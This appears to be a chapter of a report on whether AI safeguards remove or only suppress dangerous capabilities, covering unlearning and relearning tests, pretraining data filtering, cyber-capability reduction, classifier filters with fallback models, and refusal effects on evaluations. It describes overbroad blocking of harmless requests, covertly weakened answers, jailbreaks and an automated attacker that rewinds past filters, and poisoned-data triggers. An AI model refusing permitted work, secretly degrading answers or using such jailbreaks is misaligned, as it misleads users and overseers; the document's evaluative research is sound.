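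A probe can learn from its own training examples, though, especially when the test questions concern the same invented authors. The best control would be a model never trained on the forget set, because anything the probes recovered from it would come from their own training or from guessing. The study mainly compares the unlearned models with the original model, so its results probably overstate how much the unlearned models retained. They are still good evidence that these models retained more than their ordinary answers showed.

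### How quickly a model relearns

Another test is to retrain the model on a little of the forgotten material. A model that has really lost the knowledge should take about as long to learn it as one that never had it. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of a set of news articles. The table shows how closely each model's continuation of an article then matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 56.3.

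| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

The models unlearned with NPO and SAM had seemed to forget the articles almost completely, but 75 steps of relearning brought back most of their original score, even though SAM was designed to resist this kind of relearning. The models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO ended well above the original score, so some of their improvement was probably new learning rather than recovery. Here too, training a model that had never seen the articles in the same way would show how much.

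PARS, the researchers' own method, trains probes to extract as much as they can from the hidden layers, then trains the model to make those probes fail. It helped, but less than the paper claims. The text reports a 61% reduction compared with SAM after relearning, but the reduction calculated from the scores in the paper's table is about 35%.

Yoon, Jun and No describe a cleaner test that uses poisoned data. Researchers train a model on examples that teach it a bad habit, such as giving a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears. They then try to make the model unlearn those examples, called the forget set, and check whether the habit is gone. A refusal can't hide a failure, because the habit shows up on questions outside the forget set. Existing unlearning methods often fail this test.

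### Restoring a forgotten class of images

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore forgotten knowledge in image classifiers, which are much simpler than chatbots. They took a vision model already trained on a large image collection and trained it further on two smaller collections of ten classes each. They then tested twelve methods for making it forget one class from each collection, birds from the first and gas pumps from the second.

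To find where a model represented birds, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. They picked the features that best identified birds. Switching these off in the original model cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and barely affected the other classes. They then moved the same features in the unlearned model towards their original values:

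new value = *u* + *α* × (*o* − *u*)

Here *u* is the feature's value in the unlearned model and *o* is its value in the original. If *α* were 1, the new value would equal the original. The researchers set *α* to 10, which overshoots the original value. A feature that unlearning had lowered from 1.0 to 0.2 would go to 8.2.

The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class before restoration and the highest accuracy afterwards at any of three layers. All figures are percentages.

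| Method | Birds before | Birds after | Gas pumps before | Gas pumps after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retraining without the class | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| SSD | 1.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 38.6 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Retraining is the reference case in the definition of unlearning, yet restoration worked almost completely on the retrained model. This was because the researchers retrained from the vision model's earlier weights, which came from the large image collection, rather than from scratch. The retrained model had never been trained on the birds in the forget set, but it had already learned features that could identify birds. By Yoon, Jun and No's definition, it had unlearned the smaller collection's birds perfectly, while Jang and colleagues count it as suppression. Both are right, because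 the first judgment is about a dataset's influence and the second is about whether the ability is present. For dangerous abilities, the important question is whether the ability is present.

EU-K, which resets some layers and retrains them, was the only method that resisted restoration completely. The model may still have kept some trace of birds, with the new layers unable to turn bird features into the label "bird".

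The high scores have a similar weakness. Jang and colleagues copied the missing values from the original model and amplified them, so they supplied some of the information they then found. The results show that the later layers could still use bird features, but are weaker evidence that the unlearned model would produce those features itself. They also caution that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights, and that language models may store information differently.

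### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns something, there is nothing to suppress. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. Each had 6.9 billion weights, about as many as the models in most of the refusal experiments.

Hundreds of millions of documents are too many to examine closely, so the researchers built a filter in two stages. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects, and a simple program searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few matches to need a closer look and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then separated the remaining documents that were really about dangerous biology from those that only used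 some of its vocabulary. The classifier had learned from about 198,000 labelled documents, and running it took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

The researchers trained one model with a stronger filter that removed every document the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage, including many harmless ones. For another model, they used the same filter in the main stage but used the classifier in a shorter final stage on better-quality text. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. To make up for the missing documents, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining ones more than once.

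Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each possible answer separately, so it can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

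The researchers found no loss on general tests of reading, common sense and knowledge outside biology. Filtering also left enough ordinary biology in the data for the models to keep much of their harmless knowledge of the subject. But the researchers warn that removing so many documents could have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on the scientific documents the word list had come from, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology at all.

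This is much better evidence of removal than a low score on the forget set. If the knowledge had been only lightly suppressed, unrelated training should have brought some of it back, as it did with refusals. The filtered models behaved more as if they had never learned it.

A determined person could still teach the models the missing ability. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 10,000 steps could cheaply run several thousand more. They think finding good training material would be harder. The relatively harmless dataset and tests in this field cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data would probably take more expertise to collect.

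### When the missing facts are in the prompt

Filtering training data removes facts, but the model can still understand those facts when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested filtered models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The models answered well when they had the summary. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore find much of what its developer had removed.

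Circuit breaking made models fail these questions even when the prompt contained the answer, so it addresses a weakness of filtering. The two methods together resisted several attacks better than either did alone. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models on the dangerous documents and put the summaries in the prompt.

How much this matters depends on where the facts come from. If a search engine supplies them, the person could have searched without the model, so the model may add little. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this weakness in models that a company keeps on its own computers. The company could train a model without the dangerous facts, then connect it to a database of them for customers it trusts. An outsider who tested the public version could correctly find that the weights lacked the knowledge, even though the company could still offer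 it through the database.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that confident mistakes would be harder to correct than gaps in their knowledge. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering has worked less well on bad behaviour than on facts. Models whose training data excluded toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that a precise fact comes from a few documents, so removing them removes the fact, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise without any particular knowledge.

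All these results come from small models that were weak for their size and not trained as chatbots, and the tests covered facts rather than practical help with a weapon. Outsiders can't easily judge whether filtering works as well in a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues name Anthropic among several leading developers that had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data by 2025, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

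### Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and disclosed that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them more than its other abilities. The company had just restricted access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of that model's hacking skills, and wanted to try new safeguards on a less capable one.

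The announcement doesn't describe the method or the size of the reduction. It says that Opus 4.7's cyber abilities are less advanced than Mythos Preview's, but Mythos Preview is the stronger model in general, so it would probably have been better at hacking anyway. To show what the experiment achieved, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction.

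Opus 4.7 didn't get worse at programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that it scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. These scores are equally consistent with a successful reduction that spared programming and one that did very little.

Anthropic also added classifiers that block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply to a verification programme if they wanted to use the model for work such as finding vulnerabilities. These measures suggest that the company expected a useful amount of hacking ability to remain. Outsiders can say only that Anthropic tried to reduce this ability in the model's weights and then relied on suppression for what was left.

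### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Chinese developers had a stronger reason to act on the weights, because they often publish them and can't control a filter on someone else's computer. In a November 2026 news report, Ding and Anderson say that hackers had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. They also report that China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. A developer might therefore reduce a model's hacking ability to prevent harm, to keep selling it abroad, or both.

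Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, disclosed the most about its results. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by early November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found cyber material in its text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and in its reinforcement learning tasks, some of which rewarded the model for finding vulnerabilities. It removed the material from both and kept the general programming data.

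Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the measures to curb hacking, using an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro kept about nine-tenths of the unreduced version's score. It still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which was already fairly capable. In tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, reported by NIST, the American standards agency, Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

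Moonshot's method is therefore meant to remove hacking ability, but it reduced it only modestly. The company didn't claim more than that. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model can be very good at hacking without doing so. Its figures also don't show how quickly someone with the weights could train the lost ability back. If a few hundred training steps were enough, the lower score would mean little in practice.

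The version that scored 90.5% is also a real case of a company measuring an ability and not releasing it. That version has different weights from the public K3.1 Pro, so no prompt or jailbreak can turn the public model into it, although more training might.

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company limited cyber training to defensive uses, such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. The Straits Times' report under the same headline adds reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without its source code.

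Tencent had its own security staff test Hy4, and they saw no evidence of "higher risks" from people using it to hack, though it isn't clear higher than what. Without a comparison like Moonshot's, the result could mean that filtering worked, that Hy4 wouldn't have been good at hacking anyway or that the tests didn't show its full ability. Tencent promised to publish the weights later with a report on its safety testing. It had trained an earlier preview of Hy4 using data developed with its experts in several fields, including security, so the report would be more useful if Tencent explained in it whether any of that data remained in the training set.

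### Why hacking is harder to remove than facts

A limited number of papers describe which mutations let a bird flu virus spread through the air, and they use words that rarely occur elsewhere, so a word search can find most of them. Removing them from a model's training data takes out very little that the model needs for writing emails or solving equations.

Hacking has no such clear boundary. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what it does with unusual input and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended. A model that fixes bugs does the same. Turning the flaw into an attack takes further programming and the ability to keep working through many steps and learn from failed attempts, all of which customers want for ordinary software work. Hacking is partly what Yoon, Jun and No call a derived capability, because the model gains it from a great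 deal of training that isn't about hacking. Removing it completely would require a forget set that includes much of the programming data, and a model retrained without that data would be a poor programmer.

Under its rule, Tencent kept training the model to find software flaws because defenders need that skill, but attackers also start by finding flaws. Whether the model then writes a repair or an attack depends partly on what the user asks for.

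Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because a model that practises on difficult programming tasks may discover some hacking techniques simply because they work, even if the developer removed every document about hacking. Moonshot found vulnerability research in its training tasks as well as its training text, which suggests that developers have to search both. As with biology, a user can also put missing details in the prompt, such as the description of a newly published flaw.

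Moonshot's figures fit this explanation, since a model without the specialised material kept most of its score, but they don't prove it. The company may have missed some of the cyber data, or its test may have relied mainly on general programming. Filtering may work well on the parts of hacking that are quite specialised, such as the tricks for defeating a particular operating system's defences. Xiaojian Li, the founder of an AI safety company, told Ding and Anderson that removing the material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

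The contrast with biology may also be smaller than these experiments suggest. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models knew facts, while Moonshot tested whether its model could carry out an attack. Making a biological weapon also takes general skills, such as planning experiments and working out why one failed, and a model could learn those from harmless science. If someone gave a filtered model the missing facts and tested it on that kind of work, biology might prove nearly as hard to remove as hacking.

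## Filters and restricted access around an unchanged model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can restrict the model without changing the weights, by putting filters between the model and its users or by choosing who gets access. Anthropic did both on 9 June 2026, when it released one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters for subjects such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations with the hacking filters lifted.

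Anthropic also published the model's results on hacking tests without the filters. Outsiders can therefore compare the model's underlying ability with the ability available to the public, which they can rarely do with a restricted model.

### From a request to a fallback

Suppose a Fable 5 user asks for help turning a browser crash into a working attack. As the model processes the request, a probe checks its internal activations for signs of a harmful cyber task. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model that acts as a classifier. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

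Anthropic probably uses two stages to save money. The model produces its activations anyway, so reading them costs little, while running a second language model on every message would be expensive. The probe can work because a model's internal activity can contain signs of harm even when the model doesn't refuse, as the experiments on refusal showed.

To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden cyber conversations, altered them to imitate likely jailbreaks and added attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave more weight to tasks in which the model acts over many steps, because widespread abuse would depend on them. Like refusal training, this process doesn't check whether the model could complete a particular request.

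In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead of Fable 5, and a notice shows the user which model responded. By default, developers who connect their own software to Claude get a block and a category of reason for it, but they can turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is a good model, so without the notice, a user might assume its answer was the best Fable 5 could do.

The new filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, help with building frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). At launch, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. That rate is an average over all users, and a security researcher might see fallbacks much more often than someone planning a holiday.

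### How much the cyber filter hides

The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Anthropic ran five attempts at each of 41 flaws in each of two test formats. The filter flagged attempts after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 had often done some work on the attack before the filter stopped it.

The filter fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. It published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. To estimate what the filter hides, an outsider has to compare Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which was tested with its safeguards off. The figures in the table are percentages, and the differences are in percentage points.

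| Test and measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firefox 147, complete working attacks | 88.4 | 8.8 | 79.6 |
| ExploitBench, share of attack stages reached | 78 | 40 | 38 |
| OSS-Fuzz, memory crashes found | 80.0 | 61.5 | 18.5 |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 83.8 | 78.1 | 5.7 |

The same filter therefore hides about 80 points of ability on one test and 6 on another. The Firefox test gives the model crashes that an earlier Claude model found in version 147 of the browser. The model has to work out which ones it can exploit, then build an attack that copies a secret file. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely finished the attack.

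CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw in open-source software, given a general description of it. Opus 4.8 already does this well, so the user loses little when Fable 5's filter sends this kind of task to Opus 4.8.

A simple formula separates how often the filter acts from how much it hides:

visible score = *f* × fallback model's score + (1 − *f*) × unrestricted score

Here *f* is the share of attempts that the filter catches. At the ExploitBench rate of 407 out of 410, the visible score on the Firefox test would be about 9.4%. If the filter caught only half of the attempts, the visible score would rise to 48.6% on Firefox but would barely change on CyberGym, where it would be about 81%.

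The real figure could be higher or lower than the estimated 9.4%. Opus 4.8 might benefit from taking over an attack that Fable 5 had already started. But it has its own cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user might get less help than its test score suggests.

When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests without a fallback, the model made no progress on the cyber tests. The same weights could therefore score zero, roughly 9% or 88% on the Firefox test, depending on which safeguards were active.

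The size of the difference doesn't measure danger, though. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat. The 5.7-point difference on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, amounts to about 86 more flaws.

### Getting past the filters

Because the filters leave the weights unchanged, someone who gets past them should be able to use the abilities they suppress. To test how hard it was to get past them, Anthropic used tasks that the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. The newer models had enough skill for these tasks, so a failure would most likely mean that the safeguards had worked.

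Anthropic used an automated attacker that could try for up to 400 turns and rewind the conversation whenever a filter blocked it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57% and Fable 5 to complete 5%. These percentages don't measure the models' hacking ability, which runs in the opposite order, with Fable 5 the strongest.

Human testers found some weaknesses. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past similar filters on Opus 4.8. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single simple task, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not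 reliably through a long one. The institute cautioned that these times don't measure how strong the filters are compared with other filters, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

A successful jailbreak can also reveal very little about a model's capabilities. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

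Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the incident, but if the report is right, the researchers bypassed the filter without reaching the abilities that set Fable 5 apart.

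### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

The Amazon jailbreak was possible partly because Fable 5's filters block much more than dangerous hacking. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, which it calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that barely gets past the filter therefore usually gets a response to a request in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

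Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. The company had concluded that the jailbreak exposed no special ability, so a programmer who started seeing more fallbacks in July would have been wrong to infer that Anthropic had discovered a new danger in the model.

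The biology filter was even broader. At launch, Anthropic called its safeguards "overly broad" and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It wanted to release Fable 5 quickly for other uses and expected the filter to catch many harmless questions.

Anthropic's test results supported this caution. Mythos 5 was better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That virus is useful in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also ran an exercise in which teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI expert, used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant disease specialist.

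These results concern advanced research, but the filter also caught requests from people who wanted to understand their symptoms or a laboratory report. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it on them. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic attributes the improvement to the classifier, so the drop doesn't suggest that Fable 5 became less capable in biology.

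Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The subjects a developer still blocks after months of refining a filter probably reflect its real concerns better than those it blocked on the first day. Here, the remaining subjects are close to the skills Anthropic had tested.

### Fewer fallbacks from a stronger model

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again with identical weights and different safeguards. The new model was at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, yet the public version had looser cyber restrictions and could now search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to expect the cyber filters to intervene about 60% less often per session.

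Fable 5.1 still passed some work to weaker models, including writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws and penetration testing (attacking a system to check its defences). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. But a customer who only counted interventions would have seen them fall by more than half and might have concluded that the model was weaker.

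The filters may also affect tests that aren't meant to measure hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards on. Anthropic thinks the safeguards probably lowered Fable 5.1's results. The two models have the same weights, so the gap can't come from a difference in underlying ability. Some of it may be chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test.

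Scores also depend on how the tester counts a filter's intervention. In most of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, a weaker Claude model completed the task when a filter intervened. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Fable 5.1 got zero for any task where a filter intervened. These scores are useful for someone deciding whether to buy Fable 5.1, but they don't isolate what the model itself can do.

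### The limits that users couldn't see

The filter for frontier AI development originally worked differently from the others. When Fable 5 detected a request about, for example, the infrastructure for training large models, the safeguards would make its answer less effective rather than have it fall back to Opus 4.8, and they would "not be visible to the user." Anthropic has since removed this description from its system card, but Willison (2026) reproduces it.

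Interconnects' critical post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's list of methods. The company could alter the prompt, push the model's activations in a chosen direction, or fine-tune only a small number of weights. Each method would give the user a weaker answer that appeared to come from the full model.

Anthropic justified the restriction itself as a safety measure. It worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also wanted a control that would work on people who ignored its ban on using Claude to develop competing models. Hiding the control makes it harder to evade, because people can use a visible fallback to learn which wordings trigger the filter.

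The disadvantage is that customers can no longer assume that a poor answer is a genuine mistake. In April, users had already complained for weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, and some thought Anthropic was saving computing power for stronger models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reports that the company denied making changes for that reason.

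Researchers and developers objected to the hidden limits within hours of Fable 5's release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the limits visible. By 11 June the company had revised the system card, and these flagged requests, like the others, now fell back to an Opus model. It warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison argued it should also have dropped.

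Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits in one paragraph of a 319-page document, so nobody had to infer them from Fable 5's answers. Futurism reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis complained the filters were already affecting its work, but by then SemiAnalysis knew about the policy, and one of the visible filters could have been responsible.

Without the disclosure, the limits would have been hard to find. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that means 3 in every 10,000 requests, a tester would need a random sample of about 2,300 ordinary requests for an even chance of including an affected one. The tester would then have to distinguish the affected answer from those that were weak for other reasons. AI researchers would have encountered the limits much more often, but they too would have needed an unrestricted version for comparison.

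A company could therefore weaken a model's answers in a narrow field without telling anyone, and the change might go unnoticed for a long time. That makes it more reasonable to suspect hidden restrictions in general, but it isn't evidence that any other model has them.

In the same system card, Anthropic judged Fable 5 to be well below its own human engineers and short of its threshold for automated research, so the hidden limits also didn't mean that the model had reached a dangerous level of skill in AI research. A model can help a competitor's staff with their work long before it is able to replace them.

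### Choosing who gets access

In April 2026, two months before Fable 5, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security firms because of the model's hacking skills. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix important software before attackers had similar tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* reports that Anthropic ruled out a public release of Mythos Preview and wouldn't release models of its class until it had adequate safeguards.

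The public could learn about this ability only from announcements and test results, because there was no chatbot whose refusals they could study. Axios reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later that month, it published a chart showing that the new model was weaker than Mythos Preview.

OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Approved participants could use especially capable models for defensive work, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for them. In September it restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions in a similar way.

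Access programmes can also lift one restriction and leave others in place. Anthropic planned to give some biologists the Fable 5 weights without the biology filter but with the cyber filter still on. With Mythos 5.1, it had separate programmes for life scientists and security professionals. The name "Mythos" therefore doesn't mean that a model is completely unrestricted, and two approved customers may get different answers to the same question.

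Some customers can use a restricted model without direct access to it. Claude Security, available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. It ran on Mythos 5.1 and later moved to its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic otherwise offers to vetted organisations. Claude Security's users benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but can't directly ask it to write an attack.

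### Whether the danger is marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. Anthropic had much to gain from that impression. Goldman notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5.

The hidden limits gave critics more reason for doubt. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the limits greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Futurism dismissed the company's warnings about self-improving AI as noise about a "sci-fi-sounding possibility".

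Some of the evidence on hacking comes from outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found it about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. On expert-level tasks, both did better than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute had tested. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts. The institute's statement appears in Anthropic's system card, but the institute chose its own tests and has no commercial interest in the results.

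These results make it very unlikely that Anthropic made up the ability or that the ability was ordinary. They also don't support the most alarming descriptions of it. No model the institute tested could complete Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, although Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model. Mythos 5 also failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts.

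The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model started with access and a goal. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly protected company networks once it was inside. This is a serious ability, because many real organisations have networks like these, but it is far short of being able to break into anything.

Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk because the model couldn't carry out whole operations autonomously using new attack methods. The company still added the extra filters. A critic could say they were for show, but they could equally have been a precaution.

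Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same, and both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic doesn't appear to have used the restriction to charge more for the unfiltered model. The company might still have benefited from the publicity, and a restricted release can attract large customers even without a higher price.

The marketing objection is stronger for the limits on AI development. Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favour making Fable 5 harder for competitors to use, and the UK institute's hacking tests can't show which mattered more. For the cyber filters, an outsider can at least point to a large measured difference between the restricted model and the one that answers in its place.

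## How capability is measured behind the restrictions

Tests of a model's public version can measure its safeguards instead of its abilities. SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, had this problem in 2026 when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

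### How refusals distort a score

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 hacking tasks, and it refuses 60, solves 30 and fails 10. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the model scores 30%. If the tester leaves them out, it scores 75%, but the 40 tasks it attempted may be easier or harder than the ones it refused. The result only establishes a range:

solved / total ≤ ability ≤ (solved + refused) / total

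Here "ability" means the share of tasks the model would solve under the same conditions if it attempted them all. In this invented example, it is between 30% and 90%. The range shrinks to a single number if a model refuses nothing and widens to 0% to 100% if it refuses everything, in which case the test provides no information about its ability.

GLM-5.2 refused little but was capable enough to need restrictions, so anyone looking for dangerous ability only in models that refuse often would have missed it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its hacking skills about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same on its narrower cyber tasks.

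How often a model refuses also depends on what the tester asks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it. It never refused on ten tasks from ExploitBench, which require working attacks but come with no stated criminal motive. SaferAI's result therefore describes how GLM-5.2 responded to one kind of task, and doesn't mean that the model had no refusal training.

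Some published safety rankings also measure mostly refusals. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades AI developers on large-scale risks, and many of its benchmarks consist of harmful requests. One benchmark rates answers on a scale from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. Anthropic gets the best overall grade, B+, and the French company Mistral gets the worst, F+. Anthropic also makes some of the strongest hacking models, so its good grade can't mean that its models lack hacking ability.

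### Testing with the safeguards off

Testers switch off the filters around a model before measuring what it can do. CAISI did this for its capability tests of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the available attack stages, Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI left the models' own trained refusals in place, so the closed models' scores may still somewhat understate their capabilities.

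Developers can go further and test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with nearly all requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, shows how much difference this can make. The ordinary version scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the model beat the approximate expert score of 20% after they trained it to comply and to do better at biology.

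Only some tests require a helpful-only version. Anthropic used one for many of its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5, because the ordinary model sometimes refused. It could generally test AI research skills on the ordinary model, which rarely refuses such tasks. In hacking tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the production version of o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

Testers also try to help the model perform well, for example by giving it a web browser, specialised software and more than one attempt. Small details in the setup can also affect scores. When CAISI tested a model on mathematics, scores were 5–10% higher with a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answers.

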